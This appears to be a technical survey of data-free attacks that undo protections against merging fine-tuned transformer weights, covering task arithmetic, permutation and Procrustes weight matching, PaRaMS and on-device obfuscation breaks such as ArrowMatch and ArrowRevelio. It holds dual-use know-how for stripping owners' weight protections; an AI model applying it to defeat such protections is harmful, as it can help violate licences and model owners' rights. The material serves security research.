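# Data-free alignment attacks on models protected against merging

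## Background on merging, loss basins and equivalent weights

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network without further training. The networks have the same architecture and nearly always start from the same public pretrained weights, which each developer fine-tunes, or trains a little further, on their own task. Merging takes only a few arithmetic operations per weight, and it is popular. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) report that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing model weights, hosts nearly 30,000 merged models.

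Some developers publish models but do not want others to merge them. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed ways to rewrite a model's weights before release so that the model works normally alone but ruins any model that someone merges it with. The result is called a protected model. In a data-free alignment attack, the attacker tries to undo this protection using only weights, by looking for a transformation that brings the protected weights back to a mergeable position. "Alignment" in this literature means matching the weights of two networks, not aligning AI systems with human values.

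### Merging by task arithmetic

Write $\theta_{pre}$ for the public pretrained weights (the pretrained anchor) and $\theta_i$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $i$. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name task vector to the difference

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{pre}.$$

To merge $n$ models by task arithmetic, one adds their task vectors to the anchor:

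$$\theta_m = \theta_{pre} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i .$$

The number $\lambda$ scales the weight changes from fine-tuning. The formula gives the fine-tuned model itself when there is one model and $\lambda = 1$, and the plain average when there are two models and $\lambda = 1/2$.

Adding task vectors works surprisingly well. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, on eight classification tasks that ranged from satellite images to traffic signs. Merged pairs kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy that the specialised models achieved on their own tasks, and a single model made from all eight task vectors kept 91.2%. Later merging algorithms trim or reweight the task vectors, but many still add them together.

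### Why the average of two networks is any good

A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks generally produces a bad one. When averaging does work, the usual explanation is that both networks lie in the same loss basin, a connected region of weight space where the loss (a measure of the network's error on some data) stays low. If the basin is convex, every point on the straight line between the two networks is also in the basin and therefore has low loss. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) includes convexity in its definition of a basin because earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks, so connectedness alone would put almost all of them in one basin.

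The name for a low-loss straight line is linear mode connectivity. For two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ with about equal loss, one measures it by the loss barrier, here in the form that *BUMP* (2026) uses:

$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

A barrier near zero means that the two models are linearly connected.

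The idea goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which trained two copies of one network on the same images in different random orders and measured the error along the line between their trained weights. When the copies split at initialisation, the error midway along the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. When they split a little later in training, this error barrier disappeared. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, while the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%.

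Neyshabur and colleagues also found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. They did find a barrier between two models trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights, so a shared starting point is not enough and the pretraining matters. The fine-tuned pairs also ended up much closer together. On one set of photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned models was 193, compared with 815 for two trained from scratch.

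Closeness matters because it limits the damage that averaging can do. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the standard bound. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2 .$$

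(Under that condition, $\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{L}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ is convex, and the inequality follows from convexity at the midpoint.) The bound implies that two models that lie close together must average well, but distant models may also average well.

The basin account has gaps. Most of the evidence above compares models trained for the same task, but people merge models to combine different tasks, which requires a point between the models with low loss on both tasks. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) calls this the least understood case in the theory. Models fine-tuned from the same anchor also don't always share a basin. In three language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found barriers between fine-tuned models that had learned different ways of generalising. The assumption that fine-tuned models share a basin is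 therefore a good rule of thumb for the image classifiers used in much of the work on protection, but it is less certain elsewhere.

### Different weights, same function

Most of the defences against merging depend on a second fact, which is that very different weights can compute exactly the same thing. (A few others shape the weights during fine-tuning instead.)

Take a block with two layers of weights, of the kind that makes up about half of a transformer (the architecture behind most current language and vision models). For a column of inputs $x$ it computes

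$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden neuron separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying by it reorders the entries of a vector. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$. Then

$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1) + b_2 = f(x).$$

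The first step uses $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, which holds because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. The second uses $P^\top P = I$. A network with $H$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons therefore has $(n!)^H$ equivalent orderings.

A small example shows how this affects averaging. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ returns $x$. Its weights are $(1,-1)$ in both layers. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights in both layers to $(-1,1)$ but leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the resulting network returns 0 for every input.

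Fine-tuned models normally don't have this problem because, as Song and Zheng explain, fine-tuning from the same pretrained model keeps the neurons in their pretrained order.

Attention, the other main part of a transformer, allows far more freedom. Let $X$ hold the input with one row per token (a word fragment or image patch). Leaving out biases, one attention head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X\,W_V\,W_O .$$

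The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much each token draws on each other token. The value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it receives. Now pick any invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ of the right size, and set

$$W_Q' = W_QA,\quad W_K' = W_KA^{-\top},\quad W_V' = W_VB,\quad W_O' = B^{-1}W_O .$$

Both products survive, since $W_QA\,A^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VB\,B^{-1}W_O = W_VW_O$. The head's output is the same for every input.

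The nonlinearity explains the difference between the two cases. In the two-layer block, $\sigma$ sits between $W_1$ and $W_2$, so a matrix $M$ inserted before $\sigma$ can be cancelled after it only if $\sigma(Mz) = M\sigma(z)$ for all $z$. Permutations satisfy this condition, but rotations and general invertible matrices do not, because they mix neurons before $\sigma$ acts on each one. With ReLU, positive scalings also satisfy it, though not with smoother functions such as GELU. Attention has no nonlinearity between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so $A$ cancels before the softmax is applied. The softmax weights do multiply $XW_V$, but they mix tokens while $B$ mixes channels, so the two operations commute.

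Real architectures change these limits somewhat. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. A matrix that a defender inserts between query and key must commute with those rotations, or it will change what the model computes. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations still allowed there are independent rotations within pairs of coordinates, so a head of width 128 has 64 free angles, while the freedom between value and output is unchanged. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) point out that the gated two-layer blocks of many recent models add freedom, because they allow separate scalings of their ungated branch as well as permutations.

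At least for attention without such complications, pairs of invertible matrices like $A$ and $B$ account for every set of weights that gives the same function, provided the weight matrices have full rank and the heads are in matching order. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves this for grouped-query attention, a variant in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. If a defence leaves the output of such a layer exactly unchanged, an attacker therefore knows the form of the secret and lacks only its entries.

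### Moving a model out of the basin

Wei and colleagues base their defence on these two facts. They look for a modification $\eta$ of the weights such that $\eta(\theta)$ computes the same function as $\theta$ but lies far from it. The loss at $\eta(\theta)$ is identical, so the modified model is in a new basin that is as good as the old one. The other fine-tuned models are still in the old basin, so merging them with the modified model produces weights between the two basins.

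How far is far enough? Suppose someone averages an attention head with its own transformed copy. The new query-key product is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,W_Q\,(2I + A + A^{-1})\,W_K^\top .$$

If $A$ only scales each dimension separately, scaling a dimension by $a$ multiplies its contribution to the attention scores by $(2 + a + 1/a)/4$. For $a=2$ the factor is 1.125, which a network may well tolerate. For $a=10$ it is about 3, and for $a=-1$ it is zero. Because a matrix that changes the weights only slightly does little harm, defenders choose matrices that change them a lot.

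*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for the basin picture. Ordinary fine-tuning on a scene-recognition task moved the query and key weights an average of only 0.3 from the anchor, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix). The paper also measured the loss along the line between two image classifiers, for four pairs of tasks. The loss stayed low when both models were ordinary, but rose sharply across almost the whole line when one carried the paper's protection, MergeLock.

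This protection is vulnerable because the transformations it uses are invertible. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity commonly arises either from a shared early stretch of training or from aligning the models' symmetries afterwards. The protected model still shares its early training with the models it could be merged with, but the transformation hides this. An attacker who finds the aligning transformation can recover the linear connectivity that the shared training provided.

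### Who is trying to do what

Owners have several reasons to object to merging. Many models on Hugging Face carry restrictive licences, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Merge My Model!*, cite CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, which prohibits commercial use. Merging can also copy a skill that was expensive to train and obscure its origin. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) found that ownership watermarks survive merging less well than fingerprints, which also identify a model's origin. Wang and colleagues raise the privacy risk that somebody could merge in a malicious model to extract personal information from the original's training data. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, worry about merged models that bypass safety restrictions.

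The papers agree on most of the threat model, the statement of what each party has and wants. The owner fine-tunes $\theta_A$ on task $A$ and publishes a protected version $\theta_A^p$. The attacker can read every published weight, and also holds the anchor $\theta_{pre}$ and a second model $\theta_B$, fine-tuned from the same anchor on task $B$. The attacker has no data for task $A$ and little computing power. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a model, $\mathcal{M}$ for the merging method and $\mathrm{Perf}(\theta; A)$ for performance on task $A$. The owner wants the protected model to work alone,

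$$f(x;\theta_A^p) = f(x;\theta_A) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and to fail in company,

$$\mathrm{Perf}\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{pre},\theta_A^p,\theta_B);A\big) \ll \mathrm{Perf}\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{pre},\theta_A,\theta_B);A\big).$$

Some defences relax the equality and accept a small loss of accuracy. The attacker's goal, as Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, formulate it, is to compute from $\theta_A^p$ a model $\theta_A^a$ that merges as well as the unprotected original would have:

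$$\mathrm{Perf}\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{pre},\theta_A^a,\theta_B);A,B\big) \approx \mathrm{Perf}\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{pre},\theta_A,\theta_B);A,B\big).$$

This requires only an equivalent point in the right basin, not the exact original weights. The signs $\ll$ and $\approx$ also have no set threshold, so it can be unclear whether the attacker or the defender has succeeded.

The papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has read the papers that describe the defence, while Guo and colleagues assume one who cannot even tell whether a given model is protected. An informed attacker is a harder test of a defence, and a more realistic one, since the methods are public. An attack, however, is a stronger result if it succeeds without that knowledge.

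"Data-free" means that the attacker computes the transformation from the weights alone, without training data, other inputs or activations (the values inside a network as it processes an input). Li and Shen distinguish activation matching, which runs data through both networks and compares their activations, from weight matching, which compares the weights directly. The term applies to the recovery step, and the merge that follows may still use data. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, chose $\lambda$ using held-out validation data. An attacker with no data must use a customary value, such as the 0.3 that Wei and colleagues use when merging more than two models.

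This threat model depends as much on the attacker having limited computing power as on their having limited data. With enough of both, an attacker could use distillation, which means running inputs through the protected model and training a fresh copy of the anchor to imitate its answers. The copy would have ordinary, mergeable weights, and Wei and colleagues expect this to defeat any defence that leaves the model working on its own. They set distillation aside because it takes more computing power than fine-tuning a new model. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, go further and assume that a free-rider will not distil even when the training set can be downloaded. These defences can therefore protect a model only by making merging take about as much computing power as honest training, and a data-free attack that needs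 little computing power removes that protection.

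## 2022 to early 2025: aligning networks from their weights alone

The methods attackers now use come from research on improving merging. Merging is hardest when two networks share no training, and work on this case began with a conjecture about the order of their neurons.

### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that the loss barrier between networks trained from different random weights comes from the order of their neurons. They argued that suitably reordering one network's neurons would probably remove the barrier on the straight line between two solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method). Nearly all separately trained networks would then share one basin, apart from differences in neuron order. They called the conjecture bold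 and supported it with a preliminary theorem and extensive experiments that failed to refute it.

The conjecture is that a good reordering exists, but it provides no method for finding one, and there are far too many orderings to try them all. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of orderings at about $10^{3498}$ for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50. They proposed three ways to find a good ordering without an exhaustive search.

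Activation matching pairs the neurons that respond most alike to the training data, while weight matching pairs those with the most similar weights and so needs no data. Two first-layer neurons with the same incoming weights and biases compute the same feature, so similar weights are a good sign that two neurons should be paired. The third method learns the ordering of neurons by repeatedly averaging the two networks, measuring the loss of the averaged network on training data, and adjusting the ordering to reduce that loss. An ordering can't change by a small amount, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it, and the method uses an approximation called a straight-through estimator. It needs far more computation than the other two.

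All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, weight matching removed it between two ResNets only after Ainsworth and colleagues made the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%. The straight-through method gave the best results, though by a surprisingly small margin. Weight matching took a few seconds to a few minutes.

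Git Re-Basin cites privacy as the reason for a method that needs no data. Two organisations might each hold a biased dataset that they may not share, and still want one model that works on both. To imitate this, the paper's experiment split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, so that one network saw mostly the first 50 classes and the other mostly the last 50. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss on the combined data than either original, but not a higher accuracy. An attacker with no data for the protected task is in much the same position and can use the same method.

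### Matching neurons as an assignment problem

Take the two-layer block from the background section, with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and a reference block with weights $\bar W_1$ and $\bar W_2$. Leaving out biases, weight matching looks for the permutation $P$ that minimises

$$\|\bar W_1 - PW_1\|^2 + \|\bar W_2 - W_2P^\top\|^2 .$$

Reordering a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so when one expands the squares, only the cross terms depend on $P$. Write $\langle X, Y\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. Minimising the distance is then the same as maximising

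$$\langle P, S\rangle, \qquad S = \bar W_1W_1^\top + \bar W_2^\top W_2 .$$

The entry $S_{ij}$ is a similarity score between neuron $i$ of the reference and neuron $j$ of the other block. It is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The task is to pick one entry from each row and each column of $S$ so that the total is as large as possible, which is known as the linear assignment problem.

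For example, suppose that a block has one input, one output and three hidden neurons, so that each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight. Let the reference neurons be $(4,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(1,1)$. The other block is a fine-tuned copy with its neurons shuffled, and they are now $(2,4)$, $(1,2)$ and $(5,1)$. The scores are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 6 & 21\\ 16 & 8 & 13\\ 6 & 3 & 6\end{pmatrix}.$$

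Choosing the best score in each row does not work. The third reference neuron scores 6 with the first and third candidates but only 3 with the second, which is its true partner. Small weights give small scores, so candidates with larger weights can outscore the true partner. The one-to-one rule corrects this because each candidate can be matched only once.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every ordering. It relies on the fact that an assignment uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes every assignment's total by the same amount and leaves the best one unchanged. First turn the scores into costs by subtracting each score from the largest in its row. Then subtract from each column its smallest cost. Only the middle column changes, by 3:

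$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 15 & 0\\ 0 & 8 & 3\\ 0 & 3 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 & 0\\ 0 & 5 & 3\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

No cost is negative, so an assignment that uses only zeros must be optimal. The one here pairs the first reference neuron with the third candidate, the second with the first, and the third with the second. Its total score is $21+16+3=40$, and it reduces the squared distance between the blocks from 31 to 3. The remaining distance comes from fine-tuning. In larger problems, the zeros may not allow a complete assignment at first, so the algorithm shifts more rows and columns until they do. For $n$ neurons, the number of steps grows as $n^3$, much more slowly than the $n!$ possible orderings.

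### Whole networks and single blocks

In an ordinary deep network, the outputs of one hidden layer are the inputs of the next. Reordering layer $\ell-1$ therefore also reorders the columns of $W_\ell$, while reordering layer $\ell$ reorders its rows, and the term that weight matching has to maximise for layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\langle \bar W_\ell,\; P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top\rangle .$$

The best $P_\ell$ now depends on $P_{\ell-1}$, which depends on $P_{\ell-2}$, and so on. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that with more than two layers of weights the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one. (Activation matching avoids this difficulty, because it can compare the outputs of each layer separately.)

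Their way round it is to solve for one layer at a time. With all the other permutations held fixed, the best $P_\ell$ is an ordinary assignment problem with the score matrix

$$\bar W_\ell P_{\ell-1}W_\ell^\top + \bar W_{\ell+1}^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}.$$

The algorithm starts with the units of every layer in their existing order, goes through the layers in random order, and repeats until nothing changes. It always terminates, but it can stop before finding the best ordering, so when it fails to remove a barrier, a better ordering may still exist.

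Transformers make the problem much easier. Each block adds its output to a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and later blocks read from that vector. The hidden neurons of a two-layer block connect only to the residual stream, so if the stream's coordinates are in the same order in both models, the permutation inside one block does not affect any other block. Each block is then a single assignment problem, like the one with three neurons, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly.

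Models fine-tuned from the same anchor share residual-stream coordinates, which transformers trained separately from scratch need not do. A defence that only inserts matrices inside blocks leaves these coordinates unchanged. If the matrices are secret permutations, an attacker can therefore align each block separately and exactly, which no known method can do for deep networks in general.

### Rotations and the Procrustes problem

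Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that linear relationships more general than permutations connect separately trained networks. Attention layers allow such relationships, because any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the query and key weights without changing the layer's output. Orthogonal matrices are the most convenient of these to search over. They satisfy $RR^\top = I$ and represent rotations, with or without a reflection.

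Let $W$ be the matrix to move and $\bar W$ the reference. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal $R$ that minimises $\|WR - \bar W\|$. Multiplying by $R$ does not change the norm of $W$, so again only the cross term matters, and the task is to maximise $\langle R, W^\top\bar W\rangle$. Take the singular value decomposition

$$W^\top \bar W = U\Sigma V^\top ,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_i$. The quantity to maximise becomes

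$$\langle R,\, U\Sigma V^\top\rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(U^\top RV)_{ii} .$$

The matrix $U^\top RV$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum can be at most $\sum_i\sigma_i$. It reaches that value when $U^\top RV = I$, which gives

$$R = UV^\top .$$

The solution takes one matrix product and one decomposition, with no iterative search. Crystallographers use nearly the same calculation, called the Kabsch algorithm, to lay one molecule over another, though their version normally excludes reflections.

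As an example, let the anchor be $\bar W$, let fine-tuning change one entry from 2 to 3, and let the owner then hide the result by multiplying it by a quarter turn $A$:

$$\bar W = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad WA = \begin{pmatrix} 0&-3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker sees $WA$ and $\bar W$, and computes

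$$(WA)^\top\bar W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\-6&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Therefore $R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$. This is the inverse of $A$, so $WAR = W$. The squared distance to the anchor falls from 15 to 1.

Recovery is not always exact. Let $Q$ be the orthogonal matrix that best aligns the unprotected $W$ with the anchor. Since $AR$ is orthogonal whenever $A$ and $R$ are, the attacker's best choice is $R = A^\top Q$, and the recovered matrix is $WAR = WQ$. In the example, $Q$ is the identity. In general, it is a small rotation that depends only on the fine-tuning. As long as the solution is unique, the recovered matrix does not depend on the secret $A$, so an owner gains nothing by choosing one orthogonal matrix over another. The same argument applies to permutations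 and the assignment problem. It does not apply to general invertible matrices, because multiplying one by an orthogonal matrix does not usually give an orthogonal matrix. MergeLock later used general invertible matrices for its protection, and the natural tool against them is least squares.

### Procrustes applied to transformers

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, turned this calculation into a matching method for whole transformers. They match the two-layer blocks by linear assignment and the attention heads by Procrustes. In a head, the query and key weights must turn together, since $W_QR(W_KR)^\top = W_QW_K^\top$ only if both use the same $R$. The best rotation therefore has to bring both matrices close to their references at once. This changes only the matrix to decompose, which (again leaving out biases) is now

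$$W_Q^\top\bar W_Q + W_K^\top\bar W_K .$$

The value and output weights share a second rotation, found in the same way from $W_V^\top\bar W_V + W_O\bar W_O^\top$. An optional step multiplies the query weights by a number $a$ and divides the key weights by it. In practice $a$ is usually close to 1.

Their aim was to improve ordinary merging, which they call fusion. They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa-base and the larger DeBERTa-v3-large, on five datasets for recognising emotions and six for finding names in text. They then merged the models in pairs, with and without matching the attention layers first. They also merged all the name-finding models for each architecture and tested the result on a dataset that none of them had seen. The scores for simple averaging are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale up to 100:

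| Test | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, matched | DeBERTa, plain | DeBERTa, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 35.87 | 35.87 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Names | 60.88 | 60.88 | 27.54 | 31.31 |
| Names, unseen dataset | 26.86 | 26.87 | 10.80 | 23.30 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching consistently improves merging, and that larger models benefit more because they have more parameters to align. The table supports a weaker claim. DeBERTa improved on both name-finding tests, and its score on the unseen dataset more than doubled, but scores barely changed in the other four comparisons. The most likely reason for the RoBERTa results is that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are already aligned, so the best rotation barely changes them.

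An experiment with two vision transformers is even less informative. Simple averaging gave 7.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without matching and 10.22% with it, while random guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. A stronger merging method, which already aligned the networks using their activations, gave 32.08% without matching and 32.50% with it.

The procedure yields only small gains on ordinary models, but it also does them little harm, so an attacker can run it without knowing whether a model is protected. Even an attacker with little computing power can use the procedure. Matching a pair of DeBERTa models took 1.59 seconds on average, compared with about 13,000 seconds (three and a half hours) to fine-tune one.

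### Why a merging attacker has an easier problem

Researchers aligning separately trained networks could not be sure that a good alignment existed. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a counterexample, a pair of low-loss solutions that no reordering connects, although stochastic gradient descent would not normally find them. For a protected model, a good alignment certainly exists, because inverting the owner's transformation restores the original weights.

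The attacker also has a fixed target, the anchor. *Git Re-Basin* aligns one network with another, and aligning a network with each of several partners separately does not show that one reordering suits them all. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reported that existing evidence supported only the pairwise claim and that the stronger one remained open. An attacker merging five fine-tuned models needs one reordering of the protected model that suits the other four. Aligning that model with the anchor provides this, because the other four already lie close to the anchor.

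The attacker's biggest advantage is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little. The protected weights are $T(\theta_{pre}+\tau)$, where $T$ is the owner's transformation and $\tau$ the task vector. If the attacker applies the correct inverse, the distance to the anchor $\theta_{pre}$ is just the length of $\tau$, while a wrong guess normally leaves a distance many times larger. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on four datasets and measured the cosine distance (0 for parallel vectors, 1 for perpendicular ones) between each column of a weight matrix and the columns of the public pretrained matrix. The average distance from a column to its own pretrained version was 0.0006, an angle of about two degrees, compared with 0.80 to the next closest pretrained column and 0.995 to a random one.

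With a gap that large, hardly any fine-tuned column could be mistaken for another. Separately trained networks have no such gap, since even a neuron's best match may be only roughly similar. An owner also can't easily make the matching harder. Wang, Dong and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned model stays close to its pretrained weights because it depends on the abilities stored in them.

### Attacks on models in secure hardware

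*Game of Arrows* is not about merging. It belongs to research on companies that run private models on their customers' own devices, where the customer might copy the weights. Both fields have had to hide fine-tuned weights from someone who holds the public pretrained ones, and the on-device field has by now seen several rounds of defence and attack. (The papers described here appeared between 2025 and September 2026, so they run alongside the first defences against merging.)

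Many devices contain a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the device's owner can't read. This environment is too slow to run a whole language model, so a common compromise is to keep the light operations inside it and send the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip (GPU). *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) had already examined the security of dividing models this way. The protected part first disguises each weight matrix, then uses a secret key to correct the GPU's answer. The correction is only worthwhile if it takes much less work than the multiplication, which limits how elaborate the disguise can be. Most of the earlier schemes that Wang, Dong and colleagues list mainly reorder and scale the columns of a matrix.

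Reordering and rescaling a matrix's columns does not change the direction in which each column points. The ArrowMatch attack therefore compares each disguised column with every column of the public pretrained matrix and picks the one with the smallest cosine distance. This step uses only weights, and the correct match is clear enough that it does not need the Hungarian algorithm. In tests on BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer, it recovered at least 99.98% of the hidden order. ArrowMatch then estimates each column's scale from the length of its public counterpart and fine-tunes the rebuilt model on a little labelled data, less than 1% of the original training set. The whole attack is therefore not data-free, and its final accuracy is partly due to the fine-tuning.

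On a CIFAR-100 vision transformer protected by TransLinkGuard, which only permutes columns, an attacker who fine-tuned the disguised weights directly reached 5.37% accuracy, and one who could see no private weights reached 44.08%. ArrowMatch reached 89.89%, close to the 92.76% of an attacker with the undisguised weights. All of these attackers had the same small amount of data, so most of ArrowMatch's advantage came from recovering the weights. Another defence, TSQP, tried to prevent this by adding a training penalty that pushed the private weights away from the public ones. It could not push them far without losing accuracy, and ArrowMatch still reached 86.77%.

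Wang, Dong and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that does change directions. It scales each column $w_i$ and adds a multiple of a secret vector $v$, the same vector for the whole matrix, before it shuffles the columns:

$$w_i \;\to\; p_iw_i + q_iv .$$

Against this, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than an attacker who could see no private weights. They also argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations that cryptographers believe is hard.

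Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak after a year. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* shows that every disguised column contains some multiple of the same vector $v$. A single column reveals little about $v$, but a singular value decomposition of the whole matrix exposes the shared direction. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, removes this direction, matches the columns to the public weights by solving a one-to-one assignment, and fits the remaining coefficients. It uses no training data and makes no queries to the private model. On six combinations of model and task, it recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order, and the rebuilt classifiers' accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'.

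A stronger mask helped only partly. When Liu and colleagues replaced the single vector with up to 512 shared directions on a BERT model, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the order. The rebuilt model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs, however, so recovering the order does not guarantee a working model. Liu and colleagues also rejected ArrowCloak's cryptographic argument, which was only that the scheme could be rewritten to resemble Learning with Errors, a hard problem. A security proof has to go in the other direction and show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the hard problem.

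In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) generalised the result. They described the disguises in a series of published schemes as combinations of four operations: permuting columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a mask of low rank (one built from a few shared directions). One of these schemes is *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, which hides the weights behind a low-rank mask. Any such combination leaves enough of the column directions intact to match them with the public model. The resulting attack, Collapse, needs several differently disguised copies of the same weights and a small amount of labelled data, so it assumes more than ArrowRevelio does. Zhou and colleagues then proposed two new operations that stopped Collapse. They did not adapt the attack to these operations when testing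 them, and they do not claim that the new scheme is secure in general.

An owner who wants to prevent merging transforms the weights once, before release, so a dense rotation or a general invertible matrix adds nothing to the running time. The owner can therefore use disguises that would be too slow for a secure chip, but has no secure chip to undo them. The published weights must cancel the disguise, so each secret matrix in an attention head acts on two published matrices, and an attacker can compare both with the anchor.

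## March 2025: PaRaMS and the attack its own authors found

In March 2025 Wei and colleagues released PaRaMS (parameter rearrangement and random multi-head scaling), which they describe as the first defence that prevents merging instead of detecting it afterwards. PaRaMS shuffles the hidden neurons in a transformer's two-layer blocks and rescales its attention heads. The same paper contains an attack that undoes nearly all of the protection.

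### How PaRaMS changes the weights

Any reordering of a block's hidden neurons leaves its output unchanged, so the owner is free to choose one. Wei and colleagues choose the ordering that puts the block as far as possible from the pretrained anchor. With anchor weights $\bar W_1$ and $\bar W_2$, they solve

$$\max_P\; \|\bar W_1 - PW_1\|^2 + \|\bar W_2 - W_2P^\top\|^2 .$$

This is the weight-matching problem from *Git Re-Basin*, except that the owner maximizes the distance between the weights instead of minimizing it. Only the cross terms depend on $P$, so the owner wants the assignment with the lowest total score $\langle P,S\rangle$ instead of the highest. The owner can find it by negating the scores and running the Hungarian algorithm.

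The three-neuron block from the previous section shows what this does. The anchor's neurons are $(4,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(1,1)$. Before anyone shuffles them, the fine-tuned neurons are $(5,1)$, $(2,4)$ and $(1,2)$, and the scores are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 21 & 12 & 6\\ 13 & 16 & 8\\ 6 & 6 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original order has a total score of 40 and a squared distance of 3 from the anchor. PaRaMS would instead release the neurons in the order $(1,2)$, $(5,1)$, $(2,4)$, which has the lowest possible total, $6+13+6=25$, and a squared distance of 33.

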